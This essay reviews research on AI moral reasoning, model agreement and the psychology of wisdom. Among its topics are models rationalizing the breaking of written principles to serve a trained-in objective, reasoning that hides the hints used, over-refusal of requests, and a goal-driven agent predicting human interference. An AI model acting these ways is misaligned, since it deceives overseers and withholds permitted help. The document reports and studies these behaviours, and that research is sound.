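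His research group tested coherence with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of a statement that become steadily more attractive. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one when each is paired with the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10%. The models were much less coherent than one might expect from Utility Engineering's finding that larger models rarely have circular preferences.

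### The same model with and without time to think

Many differences in training confound comparisons between large and small models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, avoided this problem by testing the same five models with their reasoning mode on and with it off or at its lowest setting. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos, and policy questions such as whether to edit human embryos. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework it had applied, choosing from six options. Madur asked every question three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

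| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed | Inconsistent demographic sets, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 1 before, 1 after |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 2 before, 1 after |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 1 before, 1 after |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 3 before, 1 after |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 2 before, 1 after |

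Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The last column covers sets of three scenarios that differed only in a detail such as someone's nationality, religion or sex. A set was inconsistent if the model's verdict changed with that detail.

Thinking changed few verdicts, and some of those changes were probably noise. When Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode, the verdicts differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model. Thinking changed the framework labels more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models kept their conclusions and found new justifications. Labels have six possible values rather than two, and they also varied more than verdicts when the question was repeated in the same mode.

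Thinking did not shift the models' labels in a common direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled 43% of its answers utilitarian without thinking and 48% with thinking. GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and deontological labels (the latter for views based on duties and rules) slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models hardly changed.

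The clearest sign of improvement is in the demographic sets. Under almost any moral theory, it is a mistake to judge the same act differently because of an irrelevant fact about a person. Across the five models, the number of inconsistent sets fell from nine out of 50 without thinking to five with it. This is encouraging, but the difference is only four sets. Rewording a scenario rarely changed the verdict, with or without thinking, although two models that had been perfectly consistent without thinking each gave inconsistent verdicts on one pair of wordings when they used it.

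The models also agreed more on hard cases with thinking, though thinking may not have been the cause. Without it, all five agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without thinking and 6.7 with it. Madur chose these 21 because the models disagreed on them, so asking again would probably have produced more agreement even without thinking. With thinking, the models split on four of the 79 scenarios they had agreed on, as one would also expect from chance variation.

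The experiment provides little evidence about prolonged reflection. Claude averaged only 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two. Many of the scenarios are also famous, so a model could have learned the usual answers in training and had no need to work them out.

### Whether reasoning makes models utilitarian

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave far more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which does not. They asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to the "moral arithmetic" of utilitarianism. If so, greater reasoning ability would push models towards a contested theory, whether or not it is correct.

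In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. The original prompt contained the problem's name but no description, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich also tried describing the scenario, and asking whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured sacrificing one person to save five, with 100 attempts for each wording.

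| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Push: original | Push: described | Push: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

The difference on the lever question almost disappeared when Himmelreich changed the wording. GPT-4o's low score on the original question came mainly from refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of its responses. The request for advice about killing someone seems to have triggered its safety training. GPT-4o mini also answers without reasoning first, yet it always said yes. However, it also said yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which weakens this evidence.

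The claim has some support in the case of pushing a man off the bridge. When the scenario was described, the two reasoning models endorsed the push in 71% and 43% of answers, and the other two never did. But when the question was about permissibility, o3 endorsed it only 9% of the time and GPT-4o mini 92%. Answers also varied by date. GPT-4o said yes to the original lever question 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version. A change of wording moved some of these models by more than 80 points, compared with the shift of about 19 points in philosophers' comparisons when the order of two cases changed.

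Even if a model consistently approved of such sacrifices, that would not show that it had a utilitarian theory. Himmelreich notes that people who approve of them are sometimes more self-centred than others, whereas utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone equally.

Discussion among models produced a more consistent shift. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable harmful acts were, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After six rounds of discussion, the copies rated it more acceptable to harm someone directly for the greater good. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times those for a model working alone, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was done indirectly, such as by pulling a lever.

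Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models showed either less concern for moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people. The copies had the same training and facts, so the discussion added arguments but no new information. It could have corrected a bias against useful sacrifices or weakened a reasonable reluctance to kill, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

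### Moral ventriloquism

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. The paper calls this *moral ventriloquism*. Its measure comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people's moral reasoning develops in six stages. In one of his dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone at an early stage might worry that Heinz would go to prison, while someone at a late stage might argue that the right to life outweighs the right to property.

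Kasat and colleagues gave six dilemmas to 13 models and had other language models assign each answer to a stage.

| Stage | Typical basis for a judgment | Models' answers | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as rights | 55% | 15% |
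| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

Larger models tended to score slightly higher, but every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, including one with only 8 billion parameters. Telling a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, had no significant effect. Models also stayed at much the same stage from one dilemma to the next, whereas people vary more.

Some models also gave reasons typical of stage 5 or 6 for choices that better fitted stage 3 or 4, a mismatch Kasat and colleagues call *moral decoupling*. It was greatest in some medium-sized models and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. If the measure is sound, reasoning training makes a model's reasons more consistent with its choices, which favours the protection hypothesis.

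There are several reasons to doubt the measure:

- Developers train models to talk about rights, dignity and avoiding harm, and Kohlberg's highest stages reward the same language. Kasat and colleagues admit that their argument may be circular for this reason. The models that assigned the stages had similar training.
- They offer a model trained mainly for coding as a partial check, saying that it had less moral training and scored lower than comparable models. But their own figures give Qwen3-30B Coder an average stage of 5.33 and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B only 5.00.
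- Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, and people at the same stage can choose either option. It is therefore unclear what makes a choice itself belong to stage 3 or 4.
- A constant stage does not mean that a model ignores the details of a dilemma. A person who appealed to principles every time would also get a constant score.

A deeper problem is that a machine need not develop as a child does. Someone who learned ethics from books might never go through a stage of worrying about punishment. The results show that models of very different ability use similar moral language. Such language is therefore poor evidence of good judgment, though the models may still have it.

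Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, give better evidence that models' moral verdicts can change without a matching change in their explanations. They tested 13 models in six languages, partly with translations of the same dilemmas, and the verdicts varied a good deal by language. In one test, the models' agreement with judgments collected from speakers of each language ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the best model's explanations followed similar steps in every language and were mostly utilitarian in all but Hindi. Weaker comprehension of some languages probably explains part of the variation in verdicts, but a reader of the explanations might not have noticed the change.

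Training can also give a model an objective that it later rationalizes. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learned one objective in training and later received written principles that conflicted with it. They produced plausible justifications for breaking the principles and played down the possible harm. With Beatrice Webb or Fisher, a biographer can only guess whether the conclusion came before the reasons, but here the researchers had trained the conflicting objective into the models. The result shows that a chain of reasoning can serve an aim the model already has, but not that more capable models rationalize more.

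### Where models agree and where they differ

Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 scenarios by Benedict Brady, suggests that the best models from different companies handle moral dilemmas differently. They should behave alike if greater ability led models to a single correct morality. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a duty-based principle, while Grok 4.2 did almost anything users asked. GPT-5 models largely followed the user's preferences and avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most when instructions told it to favour duties or outcomes.

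Three models scored the answers by majority vote. They came from companies whose models were in the test, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But Lazar describes a similar pattern in his group's work on requests for help getting round unjust or absurd rules. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule, Grok rarely refused, and Claude and Gemini distinguished better between good and bad rules. He attributes the GPT models' behaviour to OpenAI's instructions for training them.

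These differences are compatible with the agreement that Madur found. Madur asked for a verdict on a dilemma, and models that learned from similar text tend to give similar verdicts. In Philosophy Bench, users asked a model to do something, and developers differ on when a model should refuse. More capable models still differ where their developers' policies differ.

Models agree much more on some abstract puzzles. In an informal test early in 2026, seven leading American and Chinese models all answered one third to the Sleeping Beauty problem. They also all chose one box in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39% of philosophers preferred to take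 both boxes.

The models all gave the same answer to the original puzzle, but apparently for different reasons. When the tester reduced the $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek calculated that, if the predictor was 99% accurate, two boxes would be worth about $1,010 on average and one box about $991. Grok 4 reached nearly the same figures but still chose one box.

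In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models in November 2026 how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The question came from an earlier survey of AI researchers.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
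| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Newer models agreed more closely but did not give higher estimates. The typical estimate did rise with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, and more expensive models are usually more capable. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but made models less certain, raising the upper limit of the range they considered plausible.

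### What agreement is worth

A person who learns that 241 advisers have reached almost the same conclusion would normally take it seriously. But the advisers must have some independence for their number to matter. Suppose each adviser's estimate contains an error of the same typical size, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of *n* estimates is then as reliable as the average of

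*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 241 and a correlation of 0.1, the models are worth about ten independent advisers, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the narrow spread of the answers does not reveal it, because models that share an error will agree just as closely as models that are all correct.

The correlation is probably high, because developers train on much of the same public text, including the published surveys of experts, and use similar methods to make models helpful and harmless. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that humans don't have. Overlapping training data probably also explains the increasingly similar values reported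 in Utility Engineering.

Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 model responses and found that only about 3% of the text matched training data word for word. This suggests that models learn general patterns of moral reasoning, but those trained on similar data can still learn the same mistake and express it in different words.

Agreement would be stronger evidence if it held across differences that shouldn't matter and came from sources that didn't share the same errors. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates of AI risk from a model's training to see whether its answer stays near 10%, and checking whether estimates rise with models' measured abilities. For ethics, developers could train models on separate texts, with different methods, and see whether they reach the same conclusions in several languages and wordings. They could also change a morally relevant detail and check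 that the verdict changes when it should.

Agreement between models would be even more impressive if their training text mostly rejected the conclusion they reached. For example, researchers could train several models on different collections of writing from before 1780 and ask them whether sex between men deserves punishment. If the models reached Bentham's conclusion that it does not, by reasoning that people could follow and check, they could not be repeating the majority view. Their agreement might still come from the few dissenters in the text, or from a shared preference for simple theories like the one Freivogel suspected in his simulations.

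## Wisdom in psychology and the proposal to build wise machines

Psychologists who study wisdom in people have no answer key either, so they mostly score how someone reasons about a hard problem in life rather than which answer the person gives. Some of them have joined computer scientists in proposing that developers build AI systems that reason in the ways psychologists score as wise.

### Three accounts of wisdom

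Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, and in 1990 they published the first formal test of it. Like an expert in any field, a wise person has factual knowledge (about human nature) and practical knowledge (such as how to give advice). But problems in life often have no single right answer, so the Berlin model adds three criteria. A wise person understands how circumstances and stage of life affect a problem, tolerates other people's values, and can manage uncertainty.

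In Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998), wisdom also depends on what someone uses their knowledge for. Wise people aim at the common good by balancing their own interests against those of other people and of society, over the short and long term. A successful swindler may understand people very well but is not wise by this definition.

Igor Grossmann studies how people reason about particular conflicts. His participants read a newspaper article about a social conflict, or a letter to an advice column, and say how they think the situation will develop and why. Trained raters check whether the participants consider the viewpoints of those involved, expect change, imagine more than one outcome, admit the limits of their knowledge, and look for a compromise and a resolution.

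Other psychologists ask people to rate their own wisdom. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) points out a paradox in this method. Wise people may rate themselves modestly because they know their limitations, while foolish people may rate themselves highly because they don't notice theirs.

### What a scored answer looks like

In the Berlin test, an interviewer presents a short problem, such as "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away", and asks what one could consider and do. The participant thinks aloud, and raters score the answer on each criterion.

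In 2000 Baltes and Ursula Staudinger published shortened examples of a low-scoring and a high-scoring answer. The low-scoring speaker said that marrying at 15 would be utterly wrong and that someone must tell the girl so. When the interviewer asked for more, the speaker added only that the idea was crazy. The high-scoring speaker agreed that marriage is usually a bad idea at that age, but went on to consider why this case might be different. Parts of this answer fit each of the five criteria:

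| Criterion | What the high-scoring speaker said |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Marriage is not usually good for girls of 15 |
| Practical knowledge | One should think about how to talk to her and about her emotional state |
| Context | She may be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or period |
| Tolerance of other values | She may have grown up with different values |
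| Uncertainty | What is true on average may not be true in this case |

Many people would say that the first speaker was right, because they think child marriage is wrong in every culture. The raters do not score whether a conclusion is right, so someone who reasons thoughtfully towards a bad conclusion can score higher than someone who simply states a correct one.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples. The last column of the table shows each correlation as the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the wiser, assuming both qualities are normally distributed. If wisdom and intelligence were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

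| Measures | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Chance that the more intelligent person is wiser |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) | 54% |
| Self-rated wisdom | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 51% |
| Wisdom scored by raters | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 55% |
| Berlin test | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) | 57% |
| Grossmann's measure | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 51% |
| Crystallised intelligence, all wisdom measures | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.28) | 57% |
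| Fluid intelligence, all wisdom measures | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 52% |

Crystallised intelligence, unlike fluid intelligence, consists of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. The Berlin raters give marks for knowledge, and participants answer aloud, so educated and articulate people may have an advantage whether or not they are wiser.

These results give the protection hypothesis a little support and the amplification hypothesis none. Errors in the tests make correlations look smaller, but even if they had halved the overall figure, the true correlation would be only about 0.23. The tests may not measure a single quality, since Dong and colleagues report that different wisdom measures usually correlate with each other at only 0.2 to 0.4. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) explains this partly by what each model leaves out. It lists six components of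 wisdom, including concern for others, emotion regulation and self-reflection. The Berlin model and Grossmann's model each cover two of the six.

### Wiser about other people's problems

According to the Bible, King Solomon gave excellent advice but managed his own affairs badly. Grossmann and Ethan Kross named *Solomon's paradox* after him in 2014. In one of their experiments, people in long-term relationships imagined either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. Those who imagined the friend's problem reasoned more wisely.

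*Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies of Solomon's paradox. The average effect was *d* = 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). With an effect of that size, if one person considers a friend's conflict and another considers their own, the first will reason more wisely about 59% of the time.

| Samples | Effect (*d*) |
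|---|---|
| Raters or judges scored the answers | 0.61 |
| Participants rated their own reasoning | 0.23 |
| Fewer than 100 people | 0.48 |
| More than 100 people | 0.22 |
| Western | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.26 |

Smaller samples often show larger effects when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Lin and colleagues had so few studies that they did not test for this, and the true effect may be closer to 0.2. The difference between Western and Chinese samples could be due to chance. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* describes the paradox as well replicated in Western samples but suggests that it depends on how sharply people in a culture separate their own concerns from those of people close to them.

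The usual explanation is that people are too absorbed in their own problems to see them broadly. If so, imagining the problem from a distance should help, and it did in two of Grossmann and Kross's 2014 experiments. Participants who considered their own conflict as an outsider might, for instance by thinking of themselves as "he" or "she", reasoned about it as wisely as participants who considered someone else's. The technique worked equally well for people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80. In a later study, people who wrote about their daily conflicts in the third person came to reason more wisely about them than people who wrote in the first person.

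Distance may reduce political bias too. During the 2008 American election campaign, Kross and Grossmann asked a small group of committed liberals and conservatives to imagine the next four years if the other side's candidate won. Those who imagined this from the perspective of an Icelandic citizen were more willing to admit that they could not predict the future than those who imagined it as Americans. They were also more willing to join a bipartisan discussion group.

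Changing viewpoint does not make anyone more intelligent, so the people in the distancing experiments must already have been able to reason better than they did. In the car-safety experiment, more able students also failed to correct a bias when nothing prompted them to look for it. However, the improvement in the distancing experiments was mostly in wisdom scores, and nobody checked whether the participants made better decisions.

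### Wise or only wise-sounding

Someone could learn to mention other viewpoints and admit uncertainty without judging any better. One way to investigate this is to see what else wisdom scores predict. The table gives more correlations from Dong and colleagues.

| | Self-rated wisdom | Wisdom scored by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Personal growth and purpose | 0.39 | 0.23 |
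| Life satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The figures for self-rated wisdom may be high partly because people who describe themselves favourably do so on every questionnaire. When raters score the answers, only the correlations with openness and growth are clearly above zero. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, is practically unrelated to these scores. In *How to measure wisdom*, the Berlin score correlated −0.01 with empathy, so a person can apparently talk wisely about other people's troubles without being unusually sympathetic.

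The evidence on whether wiser people are happier is mixed. In 2013 Grossmann's group reported that Americans who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life and lived longer, while intelligence was unrelated to wellbeing. But when Dong and colleagues pooled the results for Grossmann's measure of wise reasoning, its correlation with happiness and similar outcomes was −0.01, with a wide margin of error.

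Another criticism is that the tests favour values popular among psychologists. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures with people's values. Scores on two self-rating scales were linked to several values, and higher scorers mostly placed more weight on values such as tolerance and independence and less on power and security. Three other measures had no reliable link with values, so the criticism does not apply equally to all the tests.

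Preferring moderation can still be a mistake. Raters using Grossmann's measure give credit for valuing compromise, which is sensible in a quarrel between neighbours. But an abolitionist who refused any compromise with slaveholders would score lower on that dimension than a politician who proposed a gradual settlement.

### A proposal for wise machines

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that AI has become smarter faster than it has become wiser. Its eleven authors include Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for *intractable* problems, which calculation cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that have no common scale, the choice will change what the chooser wants, the possible outcomes cannot be listed,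 the situation is unlike anything in the reasoner's experience, or no feasible computer could find the best answer.

People handle such problems with *object-level strategies*, which suggest what to do. These include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. But these strategies can conflict. For example, "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in some situations.

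People use *metacognitive strategies* to monitor and regulate their own thinking, including their use of object-level strategies. Johnson and colleagues describe three uses for them: finding the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense. Their example is Daphne, a leading cardiologist, who needs more than her medical knowledge to recognise when to stop relying on it. She realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, so she asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's advice less relevant, and then accepts it.

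Johnson and colleagues claim four benefits for AI systems with such skills:

- *Robustness.* A system that monitors its own strategies could notice when it treats similar cases differently, look for biases in its training data, and be less confident in unfamiliar situations.
- *Explanation.* Justifying a decision requires some account of how one made it. If metacognition gives people real access to their reasons, better metacognition could make a machine's explanations more accurate. If people mostly make up plausible explanations afterwards, as some psychologists think, a machine might at best do the same more usefully.
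- *Cooperation.* Partners have to understand one another, judge which messages to trust and make believable promises. Wise metacognition would help a system decide which signs of honesty matter when they conflict, and avoid overestimating what people can do.
- *Safety.* A system that knew its weaknesses could anticipate failures and slow down at risky moments.

They support these claims mainly by analogy with people, and report no experiment in which training a model in metacognition produced all four benefits. The claim about robustness is the most plausible, because a system that checks its own consistency should find some of its errors, such as verdicts that change with a person's nationality. The test of models with and without thinking also covered this kind of error.

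### What models know about their own thinking

Current models have some metacognition. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which models sorted mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, recognised whether a step was correct. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 predicted their own answers better than other models could.

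But models may not describe their reasoning accurately. In a 2025 test, Anthropic researchers gave models questions that included hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 review, concludes that it is still unclear how much metacognition language models show, and whether they really have it or only repeat memorised patterns.

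Most existing tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, its confidence is right on average but does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *AI Awareness* therefore highlights a score that separates a model's ability to predict its failures from its ability to do the task. Such scores require questions with known answers, so researchers could not use them to test whether a model can identify which of its moral judgments are wrong.

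### How to train and test wisdom

AI training usually rewards a model's output, and a human judge may like an output for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as intellectual humility, and then training it to carry out that strategy. Or developers could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right.

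They also suggest that training may not be enough, because a language model produces one word or fragment at a time and does not explicitly plan ahead. They list possible changes to the design:

- Checkpoints could pause the system when its confidence is low and make it try again or get outside verification.
- The system could keep a reliability score for each source of information and lower it when the source leads to errors.
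- A separate module could choose between strategies, while another looked for contradictions in the results.
- Independent systems could question one another's conclusions before anyone acted on them.

Some of these have known limits. In the debate experiments, for instance, panels made of copies of one model did not reliably correct that model's mistakes.

Johnson and colleagues propose testing wisdom in AI models, starting with the dilemmas psychologists use for people. Researchers would write new, detailed versions so that a model could not rely on published examples, and add choices an AI system might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human experts would score both the reasoning and the decision. Other models could do the scoring if they agreed with one another.

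A language model could probably learn to do well on such a test more easily than a person could. Its training data includes a lot of advice, and it could easily mention culture, uncertainty and everybody's feelings in an answer about the 15-year-old girl. Researchers who found models using the language of Kohlberg's highest stages had the same problem. Agreement between model judges would not solve it if they had all learned to give high scores to the same kind of answer. Besides changing a morally relevant detail, testers could add only wise-sounding remarks and check that the model's decision stays the same. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace real-world experience, and recommend introducing such systems slowly.

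### Wrong values and overconfidence

The most ambitious part of the proposal concerns AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their users intend. People disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong, so Johnson and colleagues suggest aligning AI with good strategies instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, meaning that a system does not act if any of several human norms implies the action would risk harm. They also want AI systems to work within institutions that let values keep changing.

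Whether this would prevent a philosophical error depends on where the error lies. Suppose that in the 1930s an official is considering a compulsory sterilisation programme. It would bring future generations a benefit of 10 if the genetic theory behind it is right, and nothing if the theory is wrong. Either way it would do harm of 8 to the patients. If *p* is the official's confidence in the theory and *w* is the weight given to the patients, from 0 to 1, the programme's expected value is

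10*p* − 8*w*

| Confidence in the theory | Patients count fully (*w* = 1) | Patients do not count (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 60% | −2 | 6 |

Humility about the theory changes the decision of an official who cares about the patients, but not of one who doesn't. The second official might also become humbler about values and admit a 20% chance that the patients count fully. Even if *w* then rises to 0.2, the expected value at 60% confidence is 4.4, so the programme still goes ahead.

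The bias towards inaction would stop this official if one of the norms protected the patients. But somebody has to choose the norms, and many respected people at the time would have chosen badly. Doing nothing can also violate a norm, as when a doctor fails to treat a dying patient.

Other metacognitive skills have similar limits. A paperclip maximiser could ask experts for advice, imagine how its plans might fail and check the results, all to make more paperclips. It would also learn what people want, to help it predict whether they would interfere. But to balance their interests against its own goal, it would first have to give those interests some weight. Counting that balancing as a metacognitive skill therefore includes a value in the definition of metacognition.

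Looking at a problem from other viewpoints can sometimes correct people's values as well as their beliefs. Someone who meets the patients may find they care about them after all. This works because most people already have some sympathy for others, even if a theory has led them to ignore it. A machine would need something similar for a new viewpoint to correct its values.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most theories also include concern for others. They suggest that even a selfish agent may often do best by pursuing the common good, because it will meet the same partners again or needs a good reputation. A machine powerful enough not to need partners would have no such reason. They also hope that wise AI would care about the common good because people who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative. But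 the near-zero correlation between rated wisdom and agreeableness gives little reason to expect good reasoning to bring concern for others.

In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius, whom nobody would trust with nuclear weapons. The comparison suits a system that misjudges its own limits. Pauling's main fault was misjudging his, and more humility about the Mayo Clinic trials might have corrected it. Wise metacognition is less likely to help if a system judges its limits accurately but has the wrong goals. It could make such a system more dangerous by helping it avoid careless mistakes. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

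## Plans for AI that is good at philosophy

Johnson and colleagues want AI systems to detect when a question is beyond their abilities. A system that detects this about an ethical question still has to answer it, and nobody has written down a reliable method for doing so. Wei Dai worries that AI will become superhuman at science, programming and persuasion while it is still mediocre at philosophy. More optimistic writers think AI could become good at philosophy before anyone can say exactly what good philosophical method is.

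### A subject without a known method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established way of answering it. Philosophers may go on answering one another's arguments indefinitely, with no equivalent of a mathematical proof to end the dispute. He thinks people have some general ability to make progress on such questions, although it is painfully slow and nobody can explain how it works. Metaphilosophy is the attempt to explain it, and Dai hopes we can understand it at least as well as we understand mathematics and science.

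He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that may revise its answer as often as it likes. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but no one reading an answer can tell whether it is the last. It would also be hard to know whether a copy of the computer was accurate, because the copy could agree with the original for years and then settle on a different answer.

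Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing one's outlook, which affects how one later proposes and evaluates arguments. Machine learning would struggle with the first and third parts, because there are few examples of people producing new ideas and changes in a philosopher's outlook are mostly hidden. Developers might be tempted to train a model only to evaluate arguments, then have a computer search for the ones it rates highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working but sees no way to be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster. The earlier model of choosing the most convincing argument suggests that a longer search is more likely to find an argument that the evaluator mistakenly rates highly.

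A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning. People would act only on answers that most of the models rated acceptable and not disastrous, a much weaker requirement than agreement on the truth. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a whole class of problems, and that nobody would test for this failure if they hadn't yet realised such problems exist.

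### Why philosophy might fall behind

In a 2026 interview with the research group Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. There are reasons to expect a lag. Developers can run a program or check a proof automatically and train a model on the result, but they can't do this with a moral theory. Companies can also sell good code more easily than good ethics. And in the MoReBench tests, models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they reasoned about moral dilemmas.

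In Dai's experience, most cryptographers are not particularly good philosophers, even though their work requires both intelligence and care. He suspects that philosophy also requires good philosophical intuitions, including the intuition that philosophy is important. But many cryptographers may never have taken an interest in philosophy, so their record is weak evidence that they lack the ability.

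The philosopher Timothy Williamson considers philosophy a science in its own right, which differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, the training that makes AI good at mathematics and physics may help with philosophy too. But even if the methods are similar, philosophy would still differ from those fields in the feedback it provides.

Wei Dai fears that new technology will force people to make choices they are not wise enough to make, such as whether to fix their present values permanently. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks at least one of the dangers he discusses there will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

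Few people work on making AI philosophically competent. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why virtually nobody else was interested in the problem, and admitted he was not making much progress by himself. He has since put more effort into explaining neglected problems like this one. The leaders of AI companies are unlikely to delay a system because of a danger they have never heard of, but they may do so if they understand the danger.

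### Capability and disposition

In his January 2026 essay, Carlsmith is less worried about whether AI will be able to do philosophy. He works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In his account, philosophers extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, some analysed knowledge as justified true belief, which fits most ordinary cases. But suppose someone looks at a clock at noon, unaware that it stopped at midnight. Their belief that it is twelve o'clock is true and justified, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge. The case gives them a reason to revise the analysis.

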